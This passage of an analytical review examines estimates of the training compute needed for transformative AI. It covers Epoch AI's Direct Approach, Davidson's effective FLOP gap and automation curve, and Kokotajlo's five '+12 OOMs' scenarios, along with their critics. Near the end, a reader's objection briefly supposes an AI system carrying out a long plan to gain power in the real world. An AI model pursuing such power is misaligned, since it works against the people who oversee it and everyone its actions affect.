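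1. The human judge has to need 21,000 tokens, so an ideal judge has to need 21,000 / 53, or about 400.
2. The reducible loss has to be 1.76 / 400, or about 0.0044 nats, roughly a thirtieth of the figure for GPT-4's compute.
3. Solving the compute formula for C gives about 1.2 × 10^35 FLOP.

The most efficient way to use that much compute would be to train a model with about 4 × 10^15 parameters on about 5 × 10^18 tokens.

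Anyone who repeats this calculation may get a slightly different answer. Epoch AI's page prints A as 306, which is probably a misprint for 406, because Liu's constant of 1,070 follows from 406, while 306 would give about 940. Liu also uses a simpler stopping rule that ignores wrong verdicts, which at 90% confidence would replace 1.76 with 2.2. The table shows how each choice changes the answer, with Epoch AI's conversion to a central estimate in the last column.

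| Stopping rule | Reducible loss (nats) | A | Ceiling (FLOP) | Central estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Besiroglu's | 0.0044 | 406 | 1.2 × 10^35 | 1.5 × 10^32 |
| Barnett and Besiroglu's | 0.0044 | 306 | 5 × 10^34 | 8 × 10^31 |
| Simplified | 0.0055 | 406 | 3 × 10^34 | 5 × 10^31 |
| Simplified | 0.0055 | 306 | 1 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^31 |

The ceilings differ by a factor of ten, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. If only k and the slowdown vary as the poll suggests, the ceiling has a standard deviation of about seven orders of magnitude, and the middle 90% of its distribution spans about 23. Barnett and Besiroglu criticise Cotra's distribution for spanning more than 20. They argue that experiments could narrow theirs by several orders of magnitude, which is an advantage only if someone runs the experiments.

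### From a ceiling to a central estimate

Epoch AI multiplies the number of orders of magnitude above 10^25 FLOP by five-sevenths, a fraction it doesn't derive. In the worked case, this lowers the number from about 10.1 to 7.2, which gives a central estimate of about 1.5 × 10^32 FLOP. The discount is larger for higher ceilings. It lowers a ceiling of 10^30 FLOP by a factor of about 27, and one of 10^40 FLOP by a factor of about 19,000.

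The result is close to Barnett's central estimate of about 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms. The agreement is weak evidence for either number, because Barnett reached his partly by starting from the same distribution and lowering it by a few orders of magnitude for the same reason. His distribution is also narrower, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, compared with about five for the model after the adjustment.

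Like Cotra's anchors, the distribution needs a correction for amounts of compute that developers had already tried without producing transformative AI. With the medians and spreads above, it assigns about 7% probability to amounts below 10^25 FLOP. Cutting off everything below 10^25 would not lower the probability of amounts just above it, although a failure at 10^25 is also some evidence that 2 × 10^25 would not be enough.

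Barnett and Besiroglu instead treat the arrival of transformative AI as a random event that becomes more likely as training runs grow. In Epoch AI's version, a tenfold larger run doubles the rate of arrival, and a run of the required size has a rate of about one arrival a year. The update uses eight years with runs of 10^17 FLOP, two years at 10^23 and one year at 10^25, all without transformative AI. The probability of that history is about 0.2% if the requirement is 10^23 FLOP, 22% if it is 10^25, 68% if it is 10^27 and 95% if it is 10^30. The update almost rules out the lowest values and barely affects those near 10^35. It removes somewhat more probability at 10^25 and 10^27 than Cotra did by hand.

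### How slow is a human judge?

The ceiling depends heavily on the slowdown factor. With an ideal judge, the worked case would require about 10^46 FLOP, so assuming a human judge lowers the ceiling by 11 orders of magnitude. The middle 70% of Epoch AI's range for the slowdown runs from about 10 to 290. With the other parameters fixed, going from the low end to the high end lowers the ceiling from 7 × 10^39 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP. Epoch AI says it has no reliable data on how quickly trained judges can tell real text from a model's, and calls the slowdown perhaps the most subjective of its parameters.

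Barnett suggests estimating the slowdown from experience with an existing model. Someone who thinks that Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022, can write coherently for the length of a tweet but not a short blog post should put the slowdown between 10 and 50. A slowdown of 10 gives a ceiling just below 10^40 FLOP, which is about what Barnett had called a reasonable hard upper bound. This method replaces a guess about judges with an impression of how well a model writes, which is easier to form but still subjective.

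Liu estimates the slowdown from an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a human or a bot. Players were right 60% to 70% of the time after reading, by Liu's estimate, 30 to 50 tokens. They therefore got about 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token, while an ideal judge should get 0.14 nats per token from a model trained with GPT-4's compute. This puts the slowdown between 5 and 14, well below the poll's median of 53. If Liu is right, the ceiling in the worked case is between about 7 × 10^38 and 5 × 10^41 FLOP.

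This is better evidence than a poll, but it has several weaknesses. The game used several models, and the others may have been easier to detect than GPT-4. Developers had also trained these models further to hold conversations, so their messages probably differed from human writing more than the scaling law predicts. Either of these would mean that an ideal judge would have gathered evidence faster than 0.14 nats per token, so the real slowdown would be higher than Liu's estimate. But the players were ordinary people, and trained experts would probably be quicker.

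Barnett and Besiroglu propose a more careful experiment. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a human or a model had written it. They would be rewarded for being fast and for being right as often as they claimed. The experimenters would then compare the number of words the volunteers needed with the number an ideal judge would need, and check whether the ratio was the same for different kinds of text. Liu points out that this would be hard in practice because nobody knows the exact probability that a human would write a given phrase, especially one that never appears in the collection of texts used. He suggests having people distinguish between two language models, whose probabilities are known.

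A constant ratio might not exist. In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), Nuño Sempere objects that judges who knew they were slow could correct for it and update faster. He also thinks that human judges treat some evidence for a machine as evidence for a human, so they differ from the ideal judge in more than speed. If these mistakes are frequent enough, reading more text doesn't help, and the number of tokens no longer measures how good the model is.

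Even if a constant ratio exists, using a human judge weakens the assumption that indistinguishability implies competence. The assumption is safest with an ideal judge, who would notice any flaw that leaves a trace in the text. A slowdown of 53 is equivalent to a judge who notices about 2% of the evidence. The other 98% could be trivial, such as a slight preference for certain conjunctions, but it could also include errors of reasoning that only a better judge would spot.

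### Does low loss on web text mean competence at science?

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to models trained on general internet text. Scientific papers are a tiny part of that text and are probably harder to imitate than most of it. A model's average loss could keep falling because it gets better at predicting product descriptions and forum posts, while it improves much more slowly at predicting scientific papers.

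Epoch AI replies that similar scaling laws describe many kinds of data. Barnett adds that the coefficients differ between kinds of data but the exponents seem similar, so one could adjust the estimate for scientific text by raising it by, for example, two orders of magnitude. Under the formula, that adjustment is enough if the reducible loss on scientific text is about twice that on web text for the same compute. Even slightly lower exponents would require a larger adjustment, since reducing both by 10% raises the ceiling in the worked case from about 10^35 to about 7 × 10^38 FLOP.

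Extrapolating so far raises the same problem. Chinchilla took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so the formula has to hold for another 11 orders of magnitude. Sempere notes that its four adjustable numbers, plus the floor, leave a lot of freedom to fit past data, and he expects most of the uncertainty to come from whether the trend continues. The numbers are also in doubt. Besiroglu and others at Epoch AI refitted the law in 2024, and Convergence Analysis, the research organisation behind *Now this is forecasting*, found that the new values bring the forecast date forward.

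The method treats the floor, E, as the entropy of human writing, but E is the fit's estimate of the lowest loss that this type of model could reach on this data. If such models have a permanent weakness, E is higher than the entropy, and a judge can exploit the weakness however much compute goes into training. In the worked case, if the entropy were 0.0044 nats below E, less than 0.3% of E, no amount of compute would be enough to fool the judge for 21,000 tokens.

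Nobody knows the entropy of English to within 0.3%. Liu converts E to 0.54 bits per character and compares it with estimates from guessing games and text compression, most of which are around 0.8. Most of those estimates are upper limits, so they are consistent with the lower figure but can't confirm it that precisely.

Another way to link compute to competence is to measure success at tasks. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) predict scores on popular tests from the training budget without first predicting loss. They find that a simple power law describes the logarithm of accuracy well, as long as the number of training tokens per parameter stays fixed. Their approach, which they also call "direct", does not involve imitation. It avoids the question of whether web text resembles science,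 but it can only predict scores on existing tests, and we would need a further argument to show which score means that a model can do research.

### Errors that the average hides

Average loss can be very low even when a model makes serious mistakes. Loss depends on the probability the model gives to what people actually wrote, so a small probability of writing nonsense raises it very little. A model could imitate people perfectly except that one token in 230, on average, is a blunder no person would make. Its reducible loss would be about 0.0044 nats, the same as in the worked case, and it would make about 24 blunders in a paper of average length. An expert would probably notice within a page or two, but the formula with a slowdown of 53 implies that the expert would need nearly four papers.

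The formula fails here because it assumes that evidence builds up at the same rate whether the judge is reading human or machine text. Liu notes that the two rates are different quantities but treats them as equal when the machine's writing is close enough to human writing. But a single blunder that no human would make proves that a machine wrote the text, even if its writing is otherwise close to human.

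Sempere raises a similar concern with examples from other fields, such as badly drawn hands in AI-generated pictures or unnatural moves in Go. If a model's output is perfect apart from a few giveaways, a judge goes from unsure to certain in one step instead of stopping just past 90%. He doesn't expect this to add much error to the number of tokens. It matters more for competence, since one wrong step can make a proof worthless even if the other 5,000 tokens are flawless.

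Barnett answers concerns about reliability with the length requirement. He thinks the main difficulty in automating intellectual work is getting a machine to reason reliably over long stretches, and a model that makes obvious mistakes won't pass as an expert for 21,000 tokens. This is a good defence of k-performance as a standard if real judges measure it, but it doesn't justify calculating k-performance from the loss, because models with the same loss could make 24 blunders per paper or none. There is no particular reason to expect real models to concentrate their remaining loss in blunders, but if they did, the ceiling would be too low.

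### More than the task requires

The opposite objection is that a model can do useful research without writing like a human researcher. A model that always used the same three adverbs would be easy to tell apart from a human, but its results could still be correct. Barnett accepts this, so he places his own estimate below the ceiling.

Epoch AI's five-sevenths adjustment takes account of this objection but not the others. If science is harder to learn than web text, or if the remaining errors are rare but serious, the ceiling should be raised before it is discounted. For example, adding two orders of magnitude for science would give the worked case a ceiling of about 10^37 FLOP and a central estimate of about 4 × 10^33 FLOP.

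Liu draws a more pessimistic conclusion from nearly the same calculation. He assumes a slowdown of 10 and sets the target at a single 4,000-word paper. These differences from Epoch AI's inputs almost cancel out, so he gets about 4 × 10^34 FLOP. At GPT-4's cost per operation, he estimates this would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output, and he considers it virtually certain that the first artificial general intelligence will not be a scaled-up GPT trained on lightly filtered text. His figure does make it very unlikely that anyone will, at 2023 prices, scale up such a model until its papers are indistinguishable from human ones. But the model might become transformative well before that point, and the calculation doesn't estimate how much earlier.

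Sempere called the approach elegant and recommended publishing it as one input among others. He described its result as a forecast of an upper bound, conditional on the scaling laws continuing to hold and the other assumptions not introducing too much error. When Barnett first proposed the method, he thought it would most likely turn out to be useless for forecasting transformative AI, though he thought the existing models were probably even worse.

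## Estimates that spread automation over tasks

Each of Cotra's anchors gives the compute needed for one transformative model, and the Direct Approach gives a ceiling for one demanding ability. Neither estimates how much of the economy a smaller model could take over, which matters because AI does not reach human level at everything at once. Davidson points out in his full *Takeoff speeds report* that calculators easily multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head.

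Davidson therefore replaces the single threshold with a curve showing the share of human cognitive work that AI could do at each amount of training compute. He illustrates it with the roboticist Hans Moravec's picture of human abilities as a landscape and AI as a rising tide, with arithmetic already under water and science high on a mountain. In Davidson's version, the area of each piece of land represents what people earn from a task, and its height represents the compute needed to automate that task.

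He gives several reasons why some tasks would be easier to automate than others. Some have far more training data or are more like the text prediction that language models are already trained to do. Others have answers that are easy to check. Tasks also differ in how much reliability they require. Driving requires more than drafting an email because a mistake does much more harm.

Davidson weights tasks by the money people earned from them in 2020. He calls any part of a job cognitive if the brain does it or someone could do it remotely, so a plumber's cognitive tasks include finding the fault and choosing a repair. About half of the world's $100 trillion yearly output goes to workers, which makes 1% of tasks worth about $500 billion a year and 20% worth about $10 trillion. Estimates of AI revenue at the time ran from $10 billion to $100 billion, so he put the share of tasks that AI could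 readily do below 1%.

### The curve in numbers

Davidson estimates that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would require 10^36 FLOP, and AI able to do 20% of them 10^32. He calls the ratio between these, 10^4, the effective FLOP gap. "Effective" means that he counts better algorithms as extra compute. He chose 20% as the lower point because a single success such as self-driving cars might account for 5% of tasks, and AI that could do 50% might already be having a nearly transformative effect.

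The simplest way to fill in the rest is to assume that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same share of tasks. The share has to rise by 80 percentage points over four orders of magnitude, so each tenfold increase adds 20 points. AI could then do 40% of tasks at 10^33 FLOP, 60% at 10^34 and 80% at 10^35.

Davidson's model uses a slightly bent line. Its code measures compute in steps, each a factor equal to the seventh root of the gap, or about 3.7 when the gap is 10^4. AI can automate 50% of tasks at four steps below the compute needed for full automation, 20% at seven steps below, 10% at eight and a half, and 5% at nine and a half. The first tasks can be automated at ten and a half steps below, or 10^30 FLOP. Between these points, the model interpolates linearly in the logarithm of compute.

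| Share of cognitive tasks | Straight line (FLOP) | Davidson's model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 × 10^31 | 4 × 10^30 |
| 10% | 3 × 10^31 | 1.4 × 10^31 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 50% | 3 × 10^33 | 5 × 10^33 |
| 60% | 10^34 | 1.5 × 10^34 |
| 80% | 10^35 | 1.2 × 10^35 |
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^36 |

Above 20%, the two versions differ by less than a factor of two, so the straight line is good enough for most purposes. Below 20%, the model's curve is flatter. Davidson wanted each additional order of magnitude to make more tasks automatable than the last, because recent orders of magnitude had added very few.

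The distance from 1% to 20% of tasks is about half the distance from 20% to 100%. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson says his best guess is that the two distances are roughly equal, or that the first is larger. He uses a shorter first distance because a longer one would contradict the evidence whenever someone enters a low requirement for full automation. For example, if full automation took 10^30 FLOP and 20% took 10^4 times less, equal distances would put 1% at about 10^22 FLOP. Developers had already used 3 × 10^24 FLOP without, in his judgement, reaching 1%.

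The curve also helps compare Davidson's 10^36 FLOP with estimates for transformative AI. At 10^35 FLOP, which he takes as Cotra's median, AI could do just under 80% of cognitive tasks. His reason for choosing 20% suggests that 50% is close to transformative. If so, transformative AI would require only about 5 × 10^33 FLOP.

### Where 10^36 comes from

The 10^36 estimate is based almost entirely on Cotra's brain anchors. In a footnote to the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson starts with her median of 10^35 for transformative AI. He multiplies it by ten, without calculating that factor, because AI that can do every cognitive task is harder to develop.

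For his simulations, Davidson raises her whole distribution by the same factor. He also reduces the probability that training takes more compute than evolution used, from 10% to 4%. If those six points go to the other anchors in proportion to their weights, the new median is at about the 47th percentile of the old distribution, so this change lowers the median only slightly.

Davidson's median therefore inherits the weaknesses of Cotra's, including its dependence on the medium-horizon anchor, so the closeness of the two is not evidence that either is right. An argument that lowers her median by a factor of 1,000 lowers his by the same factor. Spreading the requirement over tasks adds information about how much compute partial automation would take, but not about how much full automation would take.

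Summaries can obscure this dependence by leaving out the adjustment. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, takes Cotra's 10^35 as the compute for human-level AI, which can by definition do all jobs. A smaller inconsistency is that Davidson's report gives the 10^36 for 2020 algorithms, while the website that runs his model gives it for 2022 algorithms. He assumes that algorithms for training such AI double in efficiency every two and a half years, so the difference is less than a factor of two.

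Davidson acknowledges that 10^36 FLOP is high compared with some other estimates, and he ran a second set of simulations with a median of about 10^31. Kokotajlo would set the requirement at 3 × 10^29. A reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* distrusts the comparison with the brain altogether, and would not be surprised if an artificial network could match the brain with 1% as many connections as the cortex. In Cotra's formula, a model 100 times smaller takes about 4,000 times less compute. If that held across her anchors, Davidson's requirement would fall to about 2.5 × 10^32 FLOP.

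### What supports a gap of four orders of magnitude

The gap rests on different evidence, most of it informal, and some of that evidence only sets limits. The largest published training run in July 2022 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so if full automation takes 10^36 FLOP, the gap must be less than 12 orders of magnitude. Davidson also judged that scaling up the best systems 300-fold, to 10^27 FLOP, would not be enough for 20% of tasks, which limits the gap to at most nine orders of magnitude.

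He gets a tighter limit from revenue. The value of AI had been doubling about every two years, while the largest training runs grew roughly tenfold in the same time. Suppose that systems in 2022 could have done 1% of tasks. Reaching 20% would take a little over four more doublings, and so more than 3 × 10^28 FLOP. The gap would then be below 7.5 orders of magnitude. (Davidson's summary gives 7.5 as the limit that follows from the largest run alone, which is probably a slip.)

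Davidson makes a direct estimate by comparing how much compute language models need for different tests. Lukas Finnveden had extrapolated the GPT models' scores and found that they would pass 90% on the easiest test with four or five orders of magnitude less compute than on the hardest. Davidson lowers this gap to three orders of magnitude because one of the tests was almost the same as the models' training task and because newer training methods get more from each increase in compute. He then adds two because jobs vary much more than language tests do, which gives five.

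Another comparison suggests that the training method matters as much as the task. AlphaStar and OpenAI's first GPT model each had a little over 100 million parameters, but AlphaStar took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train and GPT took about 10^19. If some jobs need training like AlphaStar's, this gap of about four orders of magnitude may add to the differences between tests.

The gap looks smaller when estimated from human brains. Davidson concludes from studies of brain volume and intelligence that a brain 10% larger might add about 4.5 IQ points. Making a brain ten times larger takes 24 such increases, which would add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. He thinks this range would cover the difference between being able to do less than 20% of tasks and nearly all of them. If training data grows with model size as usual, a model ten times larger takes 100 times as much compute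 to train, so this estimate of the gap is two orders of magnitude.

Davidson also considers practical obstacles. An AI that can write a presentation only from a plan in a special format saves little work if someone has to prepare the plan. Companies might therefore get little from AI until it can do almost the whole job. Because he counts a task only if companies could adapt their work to AI within a year, these obstacles bring the 20% point closer to the 100% point.

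The *Takeoff speeds report* gives each kind of evidence a weight from 1 to 5:

| Evidence | Gap (orders of magnitude) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement for full automation | Upper limit | 5 |
| Limits of existing AI | Upper limit | 3 |
| Length of time before feedback | More than 5 | 2 |
| Differences between kinds of task | About 5 | 4 |
| Improvement within one kind of task | About 5 | 3 |
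| Brain size across animals | About 3 | 2 |
| Brain size and IQ in humans | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Obstacles to partial automation | Smaller | 4 |

The weighted average of the five numerical estimates is 4.2, if the first is taken as exactly 5. The obstacles to partial automation lower this a little, so the table fits Davidson's best guess of about 4. He would not be surprised by 1 or 8.

His best guess for the gap also grows with the requirement for full automation. It is two or three orders of magnitude if full automation takes 10^30 FLOP, and five or six if it takes 10^38 or more. This makes the requirement for 20% of tasks less uncertain than the one for 100%. When the requirement for 100% rises from 10^30 to 10^38 FLOP, the requirement for 20% rises only from about 3 × 10^27 to about 3 × 10^32.

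### Criticism of the gap

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* rates the evidence for the gap as one of the most serious problems in Davidson's work. The gap should measure the distance from the easiest tasks for AI to the hardest, which progress within one task does not show. AI passed the best human Go players when it had barely started on many other kinds of work, so the compute it took to go from amateur to champion is little evidence of the distance between Go and that other work.

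The reviewer also objects to averaging the estimates of the gap, because some are only lower bounds. Studies of IQ leave out the special strengths and weaknesses of AI, and comparisons between language tests cover a narrow range of work. If one argument shows that the gap is at least two orders of magnitude and another shows that it is at least five, the gap is at least five, and the average of 3.5 is not a useful estimate. The reviewer adds that the whole gap could exceed eight orders of magnitude if tasks that need training like AlphaStar's vary as much among themselves as language tasks do.

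Davidson's report contains a partial answer. He says that progress within one task underestimates the gap, and he raises the estimate based on human IQ because early AI will be much better at some tasks than at others. Of his five numerical estimates, he gives the most weight to the one based on differences between kinds of task, which the reviewer considers the most relevant evidence. But he still averages them, and he argues that a gap much above five would be hard to reconcile with how quickly ability rises with brain size in humans and chimpanzees. This argument is not convincing if the brain comparisons only give lower limits, because a gap of eight is consistent with a lower limit of two.

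The obstacles to partial automation are a better reason for a small gap. The reviewer agrees that these obstacles would shorten the time between 20% and 100% automation, but would rather represent them as delays than as a difference in compute. The estimate of the gap would then be based on the evidence about tasks, most of which points to five or more.

A larger gap can mean either that automating 20% of tasks takes less compute or that automating 100% takes more. If Davidson's estimate of 10^36 FLOP for full automation is right, a gap of eight orders of magnitude puts the 20% point at 10^28 FLOP, near the lowest value he finds plausible. In his case for slow progress, Davidson mentions that the gap could instead set a lower limit on the compute needed for full automation, rather than that compute setting an upper limit on the gap. If 20% of tasks takes at least 10^28 FLOP and the gap is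 at least eight orders of magnitude, full automation takes at least 10^36 FLOP. This argument reaches his figure without any brain anchor, but it depends on a judgement about how far the systems of 2022 were from doing a fifth of all cognitive work.

### Problems with the shape of the curve

Because the model calculates the whole curve from the top and the gap, raising the estimate for the hardest tasks can have the odd effect of lowering the estimate for the easiest. Suppose someone decides the hardest tasks will take 10^39 FLOP instead of 10^36, but still expects 20% of tasks to take 10^32. The gap is then 10^7 and the unit rises from 3.7 to 10, so the requirement for 5% of tasks falls from about 4 × 10^30 FLOP to 3 × 10^29.

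One could avoid this by fixing the lower points as fractions of the 20% requirement, for example 14% of it for a tenth of tasks and 4% for a twentieth. Davidson's defence is that if tasks are close together above 20%, they are probably close together below it too. That is a reasonable default unless there is a specific reason to think the hardest tasks are different, such as a need for long trial-and-error training.

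A related problem is that the economy creates new tasks. By the time AI can do everything people did for pay in 2020, people may be paid for work that didn't exist then. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson concedes this objection has some force. He suggests counting many new tasks as new uses of old ones, and making the requirement for full automation large enough to cover the rest. But the requirement then depends on which tasks people will be doing when such AI arrives, so a forecaster needs some idea of when that will be before setting the requirement.

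He also accepts that tasks affect each other. Once a company has automated one step of a process, the work around it is more standardised, and a less capable AI may be able to take over the next step. The compute needed to automate a given share of tasks would then fall over time even if algorithms stayed the same. He leaves this effect out because the uncertainty about the compute requirements is already much larger.

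Better algorithms may also narrow the gap, but Davidson's model assumes that each improvement multiplies compute by the same factor at all scales. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* cites a comparison of the transformer, which current models use, with the LSTM, an older type of language network. To match a transformer, an LSTM needed compute that rose as the 1.18 power of the transformer's, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. If this relationship held over Davidson's range, a gap of four orders of magnitude for the LSTM would be about 3.4 orders of magnitude for the transformer. The reviewer calculates that over an increase from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP, one such change would be worth about 150 times more than a constant factor implies.

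### Using more compute after training

So far, the curve assumes the trained system works at a normal pace on each task. Developers can often get better results from the same model by running it for longer, for instance to generate many answers and choose the best. Davidson cites a result from OpenAI in which generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking one improved performance as much as making the model 30 times larger.

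This could lower the training needed for full automation because so much compute would be available to run the system. Davidson assumes that AI trained with 10^36 FLOP would need about 10^16 FLOP/s to run. By the time anyone could do that much training, the world would have enough computers to run about ten trillion copies, far more than the number of people whose work they would replace.

He imagines stopping at a training run of 10^34 FLOP, 100 times smaller than a fully capable system would need. Compute that could run 100 billion fully capable systems might then run the weaker model and produce only as much as one billion of them would, which would still be enough to replace all human cognitive work. He thinks that using more compute to run the model in this way could reduce the training needed by one to three orders of magnitude, and possibly more. A reduction of one to three orders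 of magnitude would lower his best guess for full automation from 10^36 FLOP to between 10^33 and 10^35 FLOP.

The size of the reduction depends on how far the trade can go. Davidson found that experiments supported a trade of a few orders of magnitude, while theory seemed to allow an almost unlimited one. The reviewer disagrees about the theory and presents a model in which the trade stops after about three orders of magnitude. Both support a reduction of roughly the same size. The trade was off by default in Davidson's model, and the reviewer thought it should be on.

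Davidson defines the requirement as the compute for AI that can do all tasks without extra running time, and he treats the effect of extra running time separately. If another estimate allows for long thinking, the comparable figure from Davidson is one to three orders of magnitude below his 10^36.

### Later models with other starting points

The requirement and the gap are inputs to a larger simulation of investment and AI research, which other people have modified to update its forecasts. In *Takeoff speeds update*, effective compute grows about twelvefold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original model. It also uses estimates of the small share of research tasks that current systems can automate to tie the lower end of the curve to observation. With these changes, full automation arrives in about 2030 on average.

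In 2025, Epoch AI, whose staff programmed Davidson's simulation, released GATE, its own model of automation and growth. GATE also makes the share of tasks that AI can do depend on effective training compute, and users can set the amount needed for full automation. Like Davidson's model, it needs an estimate of that amount from another source.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, took a different starting point in its December 2025 model. Its target is an automated coder, a much narrower goal than AI that can do every cognitive task. The group uses time horizons, measured by the research organisation METR, only to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would take. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes with a stated probability.

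This makes the brain anchors unnecessary, but forecasters must instead judge how long a task an AI must be able to complete before it can replace programmers. Some forecasters think time horizons are too poorly defined to settle this, and would rather measure how much AI speeds up research. Others doubt that such measurements would be much more precise. The result also can't substitute for Davidson's 10^36, because an automated coder might need far less compute than the hardest cognitive tasks do.

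## Asking what 10^35 FLOP could train

The estimates so far start from a level of AI and work out how much compute it would take. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo instead starts from Cotra's median of about 10^35 FLOP and asks what researchers could build with it. He gives a 90% chance that the result would be transformative, while Cotra's distribution implies about 50%.

In Kokotajlo's story, a "Compute Fairy" visits Earth in 2016 and makes every computer a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. Researchers then have five years to use them. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so the same effort in the story provides 3 × 10^35, which he rounds to 10^35. Academic projects that used to get 10^20 FLOP get 10^32.

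The story is a way of asking whether transformative AI would take less than 10^35 FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms. It doesn't assume that this much compute will ever exist. Vasco Grilo calculates in the comments that even computers at the physical limit of energy efficiency would use almost three times the electricity the world generated in 2022 for that much computation.

### Five projects

OmegaStar is an enlarged AlphaStar. The original had about 10^8 parameters, a tenth of the number of synapses in a honeybee's brain. Kokotajlo's version is ten million times larger, about the size of a human brain, so training it on one game with as much practice as AlphaStar had would take about 10^30 FLOP. He would train it on all 30,000 games in the online shop Steam, switching between them often so that it doesn't forget earlier ones. That takes 3 × 10^34 FLOP, a tenth of the budget. The rest could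 be used to train it to predict text, images and video, and to chat with billions of people. He hopes that such a large network would pick up general skills instead of learning each game separately.

Amp(GPT-7) starts with a language model that has 10^17 parameters. Training it on 10^17 pieces of text, audio and video takes 6 × 10^34 FLOP. Users write a library of instructions for small jobs, such as splitting up a question or checking a fact. The model learns to combine these into "bureaucracies", in which copies of it pass work to each other. Researchers then run 50,000 bureaucracies for 100 million calls each, keep the best, vary them, and repeat the process for 50,000 generations. Kokotajlo multiplies the total of 2.5 × 10^17 calls by 10^17 parameters and six operations per parameter, which gives 1.5 × 10^35 FLOP for this search.

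A commenter found two mistakes in this sum. It uses six operations per parameter, which is the figure for training, but running a model takes only two. Correcting this lowers the total to 5 × 10^34 FLOP. The sum also counts each call as a single token. If a call used 1,000 tokens, the search would take 5 × 10^37 FLOP and would have to be about 200 times smaller to fit the budget.

Crystal Nights, named after a short story, would rerun evolution in a detailed virtual world. Cotra estimates that this would take 10^41 FLOP, so researchers with 10^35 FLOP would have to be a million times more efficient than natural selection. Kokotajlo would start with large-brained land animals, which he thinks might save one or two orders of magnitude. He would also make big brains need less food and give food to creatures that solve puzzles, but he doesn't estimate how much compute this would save. In a footnote,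 he cites an earlier estimate by Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman of 10^38 to 10^51 FLOP. At the top of that range, researchers would have to be 10^16 times more efficient than evolution.

Skunkworks uses the compute for engineering design. An evolutionary search had already designed antennas for a NASA spacecraft, and a pair of them reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for a pair of conventional ones. A trillion times more compute would allow simulations a million times more detailed, with 1,000 variations of each design over 1,000 generations. Kokotajlo suggests that this might lead to nanomachines or new weapons, but he isn't sure it would be a big deal. A commenter with aerospace experience points out that engineers often lack experimental data, for example on how fuel sloshes in weightlessness, and Kokotajlo largely agrees that this could limit Skunkworks.

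In Neuromorph, researchers scan a person's brain, build a simulation that matches the scan, and fill in the missing details at random. A detailed model of a neuron takes about 1.2 million FLOP/s, so simulating a brain takes about 10^17 FLOP/s, or at most about 10^25 FLOP for a simulated year. With 10^35 FLOP, researchers could run 100,000 versions for a simulated year in each of 100,000 generations, and Kokotajlo hopes one of them would eventually learn to behave intelligently.

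### Do the scenarios justify 90%?

Kokotajlo would say 99% if he relied only on his own reasoning, but he lowers it to 90% to allow for unknowns and for people who disagree. He says he can't describe a plausible way for all five projects to fail.

Neuromorph is the easiest to test on a small scale. The AI researcher Rohin Shah applies the recipe to a nematode with 302 neurons. Simulating 100 worms for a day each, over 100 generations, takes about 3 × 10^17 FLOP and costs about $3, yet as far as he knew, nobody had produced a convincing simulated worm. Kokotajlo replies that worms are harder to simulate per neuron, because their genes can specify every cell, which human genes can't do for a whole brain. But even if a worm were 1,000 times harder, the search would cost only $3,000. Shah expects such projects to fail because they leave so much unspecified, such as how the neurons connect and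 where the inputs go, and trying every possibility would use up the budget. Kokotajlo considers Neuromorph the least likely of the five to work, though he still gives it more than a 50% chance.

Having five projects helps only to the extent that they can fail separately. For a 90% chance that at least one succeeds, each would need just a 37% chance if they were independent. If they all depended on one assumption, that assumption would need a 90% chance of being true. The projects are somewhere in between, since OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7) both need larger networks to keep getting better, and Skunkworks might use OmegaStar to guide its search. In a later comment, Kokotajlo puts the chance that the scaling laws level off early at perhaps 20%, and says that Amp(GPT-7) would then probably fail and OmegaStar might too.

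Readers may also find the scenarios persuasive because they are vivid. One reviewer complains that they describe what goes into each project and leave readers to imagine what comes out. GPT-3's training compute would be enough to run a small version of the Amp search, with 1,600 bureaucracies making about 100,000 calls each over 1,600 generations. These numbers also sound large, but nobody has shown what such a search would achieve, or why 50,000 generations would be enough when 1,600 are not. Kokotajlo concedes that he described the training and left the conclusions to the reader. He says the missing argument is that performance had been rising predictably with scale, and that new abilities, such as learning a task from a few examples, had appeared along the way.

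That answer also helps with the worry that someone could have told equally exciting stories in earlier decades and been wrong. In 2010 there were no language-model scaling trends to extrapolate, and Kokotajlo thinks experts then would have doubted that GPT-7 could even write grammatical English. He admits that this answer works badly for Skunkworks and Neuromorph, so his argument depends mostly on the game player and the language model.

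Both of these depend on more than compute. GPT-7 needs about 300,000 times as many pieces of data as GPT-3 had, and the thought experiment provides only extra compute. Cotra also assumes that researchers have the data they need, so the two answers are consistent on this point, but neither covers the possibility that data runs out. A reader objects that OmegaStar's games take thousands of actions, while a plan to gain power in the real world might take billions. If training compute rose in proportion, a millionfold increase would raise OmegaStar's 3 × 10^34 FLOP to 3 × 10^40. Kokotajlo expects practice on many short games to carry over to long plans, which would avoid most of that increase. This question is close to Cotra's uncertainty about the horizon, and imagining the project in detail doesn't resolve it.

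David Krueger, another commenter, would instead use the compute to search for better learning algorithms, because he thinks existing ones are unlikely to be close to the best possible. This makes success in the story more likely, but it also makes the story less relevant to Cotra's estimate, which is for the algorithms of 2020, not those researchers might discover with a trillion times more compute.

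Carlsmith, whose brain estimate Cotra used, read the same scenarios and put the probability at 65%. That seems easier to defend than 90%, because the scenarios have a lot in common and contain little information about results.

### From a ceiling to a median

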